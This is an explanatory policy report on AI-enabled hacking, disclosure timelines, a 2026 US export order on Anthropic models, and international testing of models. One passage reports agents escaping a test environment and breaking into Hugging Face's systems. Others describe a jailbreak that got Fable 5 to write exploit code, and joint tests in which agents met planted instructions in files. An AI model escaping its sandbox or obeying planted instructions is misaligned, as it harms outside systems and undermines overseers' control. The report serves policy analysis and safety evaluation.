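Companies that find a flaw in someone else's software usually keep it secret for a while so that the maintainers can repair it. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details of each flaw Mythos Preview found no later than 135 days after reporting it. For a flaw reported on 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

The secrecy protects users only while attackers lack a model that can find and exploit the flaw. If attackers get such a model L days after the announcement, and Anthropic reports a flaw r days after it, the time to spare is L − (r + 135) days. The table shows how this changes with L.

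| Lag | Attackers have the capability on | Days to spare for a flaw reported on 7 April | Last reporting date that leaves the full 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 June | −74 | None |
| 4 months | 7 August | −13 | None |
| 5 months | 7 September | 18 | 25 April |
| 6 months | 7 October | 48 | 25 May |
| 7 months | 7 November | 79 | 25 June |
| 8 months | 7 December | 109 | 25 July |

Defenders run out of time if the lag is shorter than about four and a half months. Even if the lag is seven months, they get that full period only for flaws reported in the first eleven weeks.

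The two-month row is plausible. In June, tests by the security company Semgrep put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at detecting flaws in targeted tasks, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Detecting flaws is only the first half of an attack. For exploit writing, the relevant date is the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which Z.ai had scheduled for about 28 August, or day 143. Only flaws reported by 15 April got the full period before that date, and one reported on 7 April had eight days to spare.

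Anthropic was still adding thousands of findings to its list in the autumn. For a flaw reported on 1 October, the 135-day period ends on 13 February 2027, and throughout that time anyone can download a model that writes exploits. Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start on the earliest findings, but a much smaller one, or none, on the rest.

The calculation leaves out some things that help defenders. Anthropic had the model for six weeks before announcing it, so it could report some flaws early. A maintainer may finish a repair in two weeks instead of 90 days. An attacker with a comparable model still has to look in the right program and find the same flaw.

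But a repair protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes changes to the browser's code before it sends users the update. GLM-5.3 used those changes to identify the flaws and build working exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could read a user's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the user to load a web page. Sending out updates sooner would fix this, whereas a longer period of secrecy would not.

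### Harm that travels without the model

The same software runs almost everywhere, so a flaw found in one country usually exists in the others too. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as well as a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. Other governments therefore have the same flaws to fix as the United States, even if their citizens have never used the model.

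The attacks on South Korea's banks are the clearest example of harm that crossed borders. Break-ins at Hana, KB Kookmin, Shinhan and other institutions were reported from 30 September 2026. The attacks affected at least seven institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. It was the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now hack with ease "even without specialized skills".

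The attacker used products from at least two other countries. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese program that tests a network's defences by attacking it. The attacker used it with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and the American model Grok 4.6. The sessions ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker may be a Chinese speaker who was after money. A company that supplies a model online could have closed the attacker's account if it had noticed the attack, but no one could have cut off access to a model running from downloaded weights.

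Demand deposits at the five largest banks then fell 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Deposits also move for ordinary reasons, so the attacks may not explain the whole fall. Still, a loss of confidence can spread to banks that haven't been attacked, and to other countries if those banks borrow abroad.

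Disease could spread harm further than either of these. If a model helped someone make a contagious pathogen, an outbreak could reach countries where nobody had access to the model. The evidence for this route comes from tests such as Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, not from actual cases.

An AI system can also cause harm abroad without anyone intending it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym when they escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed similar escapes within weeks. Nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders, so these cases involved a tendency as well as a capability. An agent with a network connection can reach systems in other countries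 as easily as domestic ones, and the owner of a breached system may not know whom to contact. Restricting who can use a model doesn't prevent such escapes when the developer itself is running it.

### What defenders gain

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself during that break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and no foreign company or government can withdraw it. Z.ai also launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws.

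Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers are now a standard way to find flaws before release, though people once feared they would mainly help attackers. But the team warns that attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to them. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. CrowdStrike's findings on the Korean banks became public within two days. They show that a criminal used GLM-5.3, but not how much it added to the other two, so Lambert's doubt about its effect is still reasonable.

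The benefits are also unlikely to reach everyone at the same speed. Papadatos, a critic of Delangue's argument quoted by The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Both can get an open-weight model on the same day, but the hospital also needs staff who can use it and permission to interrupt systems that patients depend on.

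## Why one country's rules may not be enough

A government can regulate AI companies and order banks and hospitals to improve their defences, but only within its own territory. Whether national rules are enough therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from abroad.

In November 2023, at a summit in England, the European Union and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. As Computer Weekly reported, it describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through international cooperation. The declaration did not create a regulator. The signatories promised to work through existing international forums and advised each country to keep its own regulation "pro-innovation and proportionate".

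The declaration asserts its conclusion without much argument. Written out, the case rests on four premises:

1. A disaster caused by an AI model in one country can harm people in others.
2. The developers who could cause such a disaster answer to several governments, and no single government can regulate them all.
3. A country that requires caution on its own pays a price in lost business or a lost technological lead, so each government is tempted to require too little.
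4. A single careless developer can cause a disaster, so the total risk depends heavily on the least careful ones.

If all of these hold, a country with excellent rules can still be in serious danger. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a Canadian think tank, warns that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe unless they cooperate. It calls for an international convention that would eventually apply to every country.

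### How well the premises hold up

The attacks on South Korea's banks are good evidence that harm crosses borders, though for disease the evidence so far comes only from tests. Many other harms stay within one country, such as those from a hospital's faulty diagnostic software or a biased hiring program, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that governments can manage many AI problems nationally. The argument for global action is therefore much stronger for dangerous capabilities than for AI in general. Even when harm comes from abroad, a country may be able to prevent it alone. For example, stronger defences at the South Korean banks might have stopped the attacker without any foreign government's help.

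No government has authority over all the developers, but few countries have developers near the frontier. Anthropic calls China the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing the frontier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how Washington sees its Chinese rivals, but the distribution of computing power supports this view. The two countries control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). France's Mistral, the EU's most credible contender, is behind the American companies. As a capability becomes cheaper, more countries will be able to produce it, so the number of governments that matter depends on whether the concern is the newest capability or one that is a year old.

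Caution has drawbacks, but they are hard to measure. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its Fable 5 model block many harmless requests, and that keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse has lost it goodwill. Governments also worry about being too cautious. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit frontier models voluntarily for up to 30 days of government testing before release. The draft reportedly allowed 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's former security minister Tom Tugendhat has criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

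These examples show that companies and politicians *believe* caution is expensive, which is enough to make them reluctant, but not how much business a careful country would lose. Some precautions are worth taking whatever other countries do. For example, a government that gets its hospitals to install security updates faster protects those hospitals even if no other government follows. Governments are most tempted to do too little when a measure would delay or weaken a product, because the country that takes it bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone.

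### An example with ten developers

The least careful developers can greatly affect the total risk, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten companies build frontier models. Five are in country A, which has good rules, and each of these has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that reaches every country. The other five are elsewhere and have a 5% chance each. If the chances are independent, the probability of a year without a disaster is 0.99^5 × 0.95^5, or about 74%, so the total risk is about 26%.

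If A makes its own developers perfectly safe, the risk falls only to about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). If A instead leaves its own developers as they are and persuades the other five to be equally careful, the risk falls to about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). A's citizens should strongly prefer the second policy if it is achievable.

Strict rules could also drive companies away. Suppose A's rules are perfect, but one of its five developers moves abroad and becomes as careless as the others there. The total risk is then back at 26%, so A is no safer than before.

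The picture changes if A holds most of the developers:

| Developers in A, at 1% each | Developers elsewhere, at 5% each | Total yearly risk | Risk if A's developers become perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 5 | 26% | 23% |
| 8 | 2 | 17% | 10% |
| 9 | 1 | 13% | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

With nine of the ten developers, country A can remove more than 60% of the risk by itself. It can remove even more if its developers are less careful than the one abroad. For example, if each of the nine in A poses a 5% risk and the one abroad poses a 1% risk, perfect safety in A cuts the total risk from 38% to 1%.

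For the newest capabilities, the United States is probably closer to the lower rows of the table than to the middle one, so its national rules could achieve a lot. Most countries are in the top row. They have no frontier developers, so their rules for domestic companies don't change the risk from frontier models.

The example treats every developer as equally capable, which favours the argument for global rules. A careless company that is six months behind can't cause a disaster with a skill it doesn't have yet, and by the time it does, defenders may have repaired the flaws that the skill would exploit. The least careful developer determines the risk only if it is also near the frontier, or if defenders don't use the delay to make repairs. The example also assumes that A's choices don't affect companies abroad. In practice, foreign developers copy from A's models and compete with them, so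 holding a model back could make those developers safer by giving them less to copy, or it could give them A's customers.

### The American export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted alone against a model it considered dangerous, which affected most of the world for almost three weeks.

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request and block those that look like hacking. American officials, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards before the launch. The government had approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to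 foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

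The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

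Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others shared this view. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the capabilities it described. It also cites Politico's account, in which senior officials considered the jailbreak serious enough to want the model taken down.

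The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also never treated the use of software over the internet as an export. It had taken the opposite view in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill pending in Congress would give it the power over remote access that the letter assumed it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

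Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks the choice of law explains the order's oddest feature, its focus on foreigners. Officials reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users. When they decided to force the company to act, export control was the strongest power they could use immediately, and it governs what foreigners receive. As far as Christakis can tell, the government had no clear and immediate power to stop Americans from using an American model. Because the resulting rule applied by nationality, on paper it barred a French engineer defending a hospital from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal.

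The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. A source quoted in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (Dey and Shepardson, 2026) said that more than 100 companies and institutions had access. All the partners were American, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

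On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Glasswing members outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated on their behalf.

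### How allies reacted

The EU had just spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and lost it within days. The British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left presented the shutdown as proof of dependence on the United States. Many Europeans called it a "kill switch".

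The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). But he thought countries would be wrong not to learn from it and find other suppliers.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset" about the unequal access. The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", possibly countries or companies, use advanced American models to strengthen their defences. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that European access was also in America's interest because the European and American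 financial systems are connected. She also praised American moves to make AI companies act responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

Christakis had criticised the order's nationality rule himself, but he rejects the idea that the US government was targeting Europe. Americans lost the models too, and officials seemed content with that. He also finds it ironic that withdrawing a powerful model because its safeguards may have failed is roughly what European advocates of AI safety have long asked governments to do. He objects to the secrecy, the reported ninety-minute ultimatum to the company and the failure even to warn allies. His reading seems right on the evidence so far, but the motive made no difference to which models a hospital in Lyon could use that weekend.

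### The power of acting alone, and its side effects

The order is strong evidence that one government can act quickly. Washington removed a frontier model from use worldwide within hours, without a treaty or a vote. In under three weeks, faster than any international body could have managed, it had also secured lasting changes. The new classifier screens requests from users in every country, and Anthropic's promises to the government cover future models.

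This power could not have removed weights that people had already downloaded, and it applied only to American companies. Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, and the Commerce Department could not order it shut down. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, which gives customers an alternative that American controls don't cover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed a product but left the capability that had alarmed officials freely available.

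Meanwhile, defenders lost a tool they were using. Two days after the government imposed the restrictions, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked it to lift them. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy think tank, notes that limits on foreign access can also shut out other countries' AI security institutes, so fewer people study what the models can do. It adds that stopping a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. By late June, OpenAI was also restricting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, while its own work continued.

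The shutdown's longest-lasting side effect may be that it encourages other countries to build rival models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. The shutdown also gave a new argument to supporters of a plan the European Commission had published on 3 June, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and attract about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software.

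More suppliers would make Europe less vulnerable to a decision in Washington, but would also mean more developers who could make a mistake. In the example with ten developers, an eleventh raises the yearly risk from 26% to 27% if it is as careful as those in country A, and to 30% if it is as careless as the rest. It is too early to tell whether the shutdown will have this effect. The Commission has not settled who will pay for its plan, and critics quoted by Nolan call the package feeble. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, would prefer Europe to build smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the American ones.

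### Whether two governments would be enough

Many critics of global regulation accept that one country's rules are not enough but deny that every country has to be part of the solution. If almost all the frontier developers are in the United States and China, an agreement between those two would cover most of the danger. If nine of the ten developers in the example were in those two countries and an agreement made them perfectly safe, the only remaining risk would be the 5% from the tenth. Two governments can also negotiate faster than 190.

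Chatham House says that most international institutions cannot enforce rules on powerful states and companies, and lack the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI. The United Nations usually decides by consensus, so its members may agree only on what the most reluctant of them will accept. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain could use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but that the effort needs both the United States and China.

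It is hard to dispute that the two governments must take part, but it is less clear that they would be enough, because neither controls everything it would need. The German Marshall Fund says that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play crucial roles in making advanced chips, and that controls on frontier AI would not work without them. A deal between the two governments would also get weaker as capabilities become cheaper. It could cover the handful of companies that reach a dangerous capability first, but a few years later developers in a dozen countries might be able to reach it too.

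The United States and China may not agree on AI safety. The Trump administration worries about losing its lead to China, and Chatham House thinks the rivalry makes a common position on safety difficult, although it saw promising signs of talks between the two governments in July.

### Whether defence at home would do more

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that governments can restrict advanced capabilities to a few actors. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want governments to rely on a broad mix of defences. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these.

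An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, applies the same thinking to emergent capabilities. It replies to a writer who believes they make AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies and so justify "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. The essay describes the drawbacks of such measures and proposes ways to improve resilience without them.

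The ten-developer example also supports this view, though it is usually used to argue for global rules. Suppose A leaves every developer as it is and improves its own defences, so that half of all disasters, wherever they start, do no serious harm in A. Its yearly risk falls from 26% to about 14%. That is a much larger reduction than A would get from making its own developers perfectly safe, and it requires nobody else's consent. Resilience is also one of the few options open to a country with no developers.

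How much harm a country can prevent on its own depends on the danger. Against hacking, a government can require banks to separate their systems, keep backups and install software fixes quickly. A contagious disease would be much harder to keep out. Local defence also relies on people abroad. A hospital can't install a fix until somebody has written it, often a volunteer in another country, and it can't prepare for a new kind of attack if the only people who know about it are in a foreign company or ministry. Kapoor and colleagues make a convincing case for spending more on resilience, but some of what resilience needs, above all early information, has to come from abroad.

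### Who gains from talk of global danger

Some critics suspect that companies use warnings about a global threat to protect their own position. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that people should take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Wachter similarly thinks the idea of an AI race serves the companies building the technology.

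The G7 summit offers some support for the suspicion. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly asked the leaders there to set up an American-led coalition with binding rules for frontier AI. According to the German Marshall Fund, their proposal covered safety standards, cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and controls on the chip trade that would shut out adversaries. These controls would hold back the companies' Chinese competitors. Strict safety standards may also be easier for large companies to meet than for small ones. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which a company with 20 employees could hardly do. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and a scale written by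 the largest companies may suit them best.

A motive does not make a warning false, however. AISI, which sells nothing, measured Mythos Preview's hacking skill itself, and a criminal actually attacked the South Korean banks. The export order also hurt the company that had been warning most loudly. The sensible response is to look for independent evidence of the danger and then check whom each proposed rule would exclude. For example, a duty to report serious incidents excludes nobody, while a ban on selling chips to rivals excludes those rivals, whether or not it improves safety.

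### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have little to offer in negotiations over what such developers may do. For example, close military allies of the United States learned of the shutdown under the June order when everybody else did, and their leaders then spent a summit asking to regain access. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby says that even Europe will have to follow America's lead on regulation.

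Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat this as a question of legitimacy as well as safety. They think more people should participate in choices that could affect everyone, which a small number of people in a few companies now make. A deal between Washington and Beijing would give those choices to two governments instead, which would be an improvement for Americans and Chinese but would still exclude most of humanity. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, has warned against a world in which two dominant powers each control a part. However, a broad negotiation could take years, and a country may be safer under a good agreement it had no say in than under a bad one it fully helped to shape.

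These countries still have some influence. Some make products in the chip supply chain that every frontier developer needs. The EU can set conditions for selling models in its large market, as it does in its AI Act. Others can act together. Chatham House suggests that they use the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, to build regional coalitions and a shared body of evidence about risks.

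Such evidence is hard to gather without access to the models. On 30 June, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. It made no equivalent promise to any other government. The UK's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it had no right to do so without the company's agreement.

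## Testing and assessing models jointly

Governments have to agree that a model has a dangerous capability before they can act on it together. As of the end of 2026, two kinds of body help them agree. Government institutes test models, mostly with the companies' permission, and panels of scientists weigh evidence that others have published.

### What agreement requires

Institutes in two countries can both test a new model correctly and still disagree about whether it crosses a capability threshold. A model's score can depend heavily on its token budget, as AISI's hacking tests showed, so if the institutes use different budgets, one could find that the model can take over a company network and the other that it can't.

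To rule this out, both institutes need access to the same version of the model, with its safeguards off. An ordinary account only lets testers send prompts and read answers. To search inside a model for signs of dishonesty, they need its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that outsiders can do this with a closed model only if trusted evaluators get deeper access.

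The institutes also need tasks of similar difficulty, one scoring rule, and a common elicitation standard that fixes the number of attempts, token budget, tools and prompts.

Some tests and results will have to stay secret. A task that shows whether a model can help make a pathogen may be useful to somebody trying to make one, and a successful attack on real software reveals an unrepaired flaw. A government may therefore tell its allies that a model passed a test without telling them what the test was, and the allies have to take the result on trust.

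### The network of institutes

The main forum for this work is a network with ten members. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that Britain became its coordinator. The Network now focuses on how to test models well, and leaves aside what governments should do about the results. This makes it less useful for setting limits, but probably makes it easier for governments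 that disagree about regulation to remain members.

In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. It gives independent testers non-binding advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, improving elicitation and keeping logs. Guidance on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, is still to come.

The American member is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Network's guidance builds on a NIST document. NIST (2026) announced that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for rigorous measurement.

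CAISI's position at home is less clear. It has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May 2026. But the executive order of 2 June on early access to frontier models puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives NIST a consultative role. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, could not tell whether the order's scheme would connect to CAISI's testing or run separately. If it runs separately, the most important American results may come from agencies that don't belong to the Network.

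China is building institutions of its own. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their capacity for testing models. The same month, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Other governments can test China's open-weight models without China's help, as CAISI and AISI did with GLM-5.2, but China has no obligation to accept their findings.

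### Three joint exercises

The Network held its first two joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, their main lesson was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, records that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The tasks were conversations, and in the best category the models gave safe answers about 99% of the time.

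The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest and tested agents rather than conversations. It had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private data and the other on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The nine listed participants do not include the United States, although the hacking part used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

Singapore ran the part on fraud and leaks with two anonymised models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Each model got 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so no real harm could result.

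In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. In the rest, the request was innocent but careless, such as one to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. An agent passed if it refused the harmful requests, ignored the planted instructions and handled the careless requests safely.

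| Pass rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 46% | 23% |
| Range across languages | 33–57% | 14–35% |
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

The differences between languages are weaker evidence than they look, because each model did each task only once per language. Model A scored ten points higher in English than in Farsi, but this could be chance. With 156 tasks, the margin of error on the gap between two scores near 50% is about 11 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

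The pass rate reflects both an agent's tendencies and its capability, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the agent did harm. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request, or if it could not use the tools needed for a careless one. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in execution failures.

Canada's institute found a clear case of this in Farsi. When the user's request was innocent, both models did better in Farsi than in English, even if somebody had planted a malicious instruction. The testers think the models were simply worse at carrying out planted instructions in Farsi, because their tools failed more often. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

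### Where the testers disagreed

People from the institutes marked the agents' work, and most institutes covered only their own languages. Differences in results between languages may therefore partly reflect differences between markers. Markers sometimes disagreed about whether a sequence of actions was harmful, and some gave a pass or a fail where others chose "not applicable". They also had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Discussion settled some of these cases but not all. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the criteria for ambiguous tasks before testing starts.

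The organisers also had two other AI models judge the same work, but this did not solve the problem. The models disagreed with the human markers in 23% and 28% of cases on average, and for most languages they were too lenient. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classed the request as harmless.

In the hacking part, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench, a hard benchmark with 40 tasks, and Intercode, an easier one with 79. All three testers began with identical settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. The two models failed in very different ways.

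| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failed Cybench attempts that reached the token limit | 81% | 19% |
| Failed attempts in which the model gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Failed Intercode attempts with signs of a fault in the test environment | 13% | 40% |
| Attempts in which the model called a tool that did not exist | 2% | 33% |
| Intercode tasks solved on some attempts but not others | 39 of 79 | 45 of 79 |

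Doubling Model E's limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because the model was repeating itself. A tester who saw only the top row would conclude that it needed a bigger budget. The faults in the environment, by contrast, made the models look weaker than they were. In one Intercode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four failures in ten attempts.

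The bottom row matters most for agreement between governments. If a model solves a task half the time and two institutes each test it once, they will get different results half the time, even with identical methods. More attempts help, but not enough when successes are rare. If the model solves a task 10% of the time, an institute that makes ten independent attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9^10). Two such institutes then have a 45% chance of reporting opposite conclusions about whether the model can do the task. Institutes could avoid some of these disputes by publishing the number of attempts and an uncertainty range with each score, as Seah and colleagues recommend.

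Even the write-up is inconsistent. Its detailed results show that Model E got worse as testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes the output more random, while Model F barely changed. The list of best practices at the end swaps the two models.

The participants wanted to learn how to test agents together, not to measure danger. The exercise served that purpose because it exposed faults in the testing that a single institute might have mistaken for facts about the model. It did not show that ten governments could reach a joint judgment on a new frontier model in the few weeks before its release.

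### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a shared scientific review, the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, produce it from published research without testing models themselves. Writers from universities, research institutes and think tanks draft the text and receive comments from senior advisers and from a panel whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

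The second edition of the International AI Safety Report was published in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes its warning that the way models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". The report also describes an "evaluation gap": benchmark results can't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The experts could not say whether current safeguards would hold for more capable systems.

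The report's most influential idea for policymakers is the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early has little science to go on and may choose the wrong measure, while one that waits for good evidence may get it too late to intervene. Which mistake is worse depends on how easily a government can undo the measure and how easily anyone could undo the harm. For instance, a government can repeal a requirement to test models, but nobody can recall model weights after they are published.

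The report has had some influence in China, even though China is outside the Network. Participants in an expert forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work with a broader membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 to three-year terms. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour. The panel still has two American members, as well as two Chinese members, because members serve as individuals. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

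The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. The scientists found that developers largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. They counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but found little evidence about which ones work. In a case study, they treated Mythos Preview as evidence of gaps in international governance.

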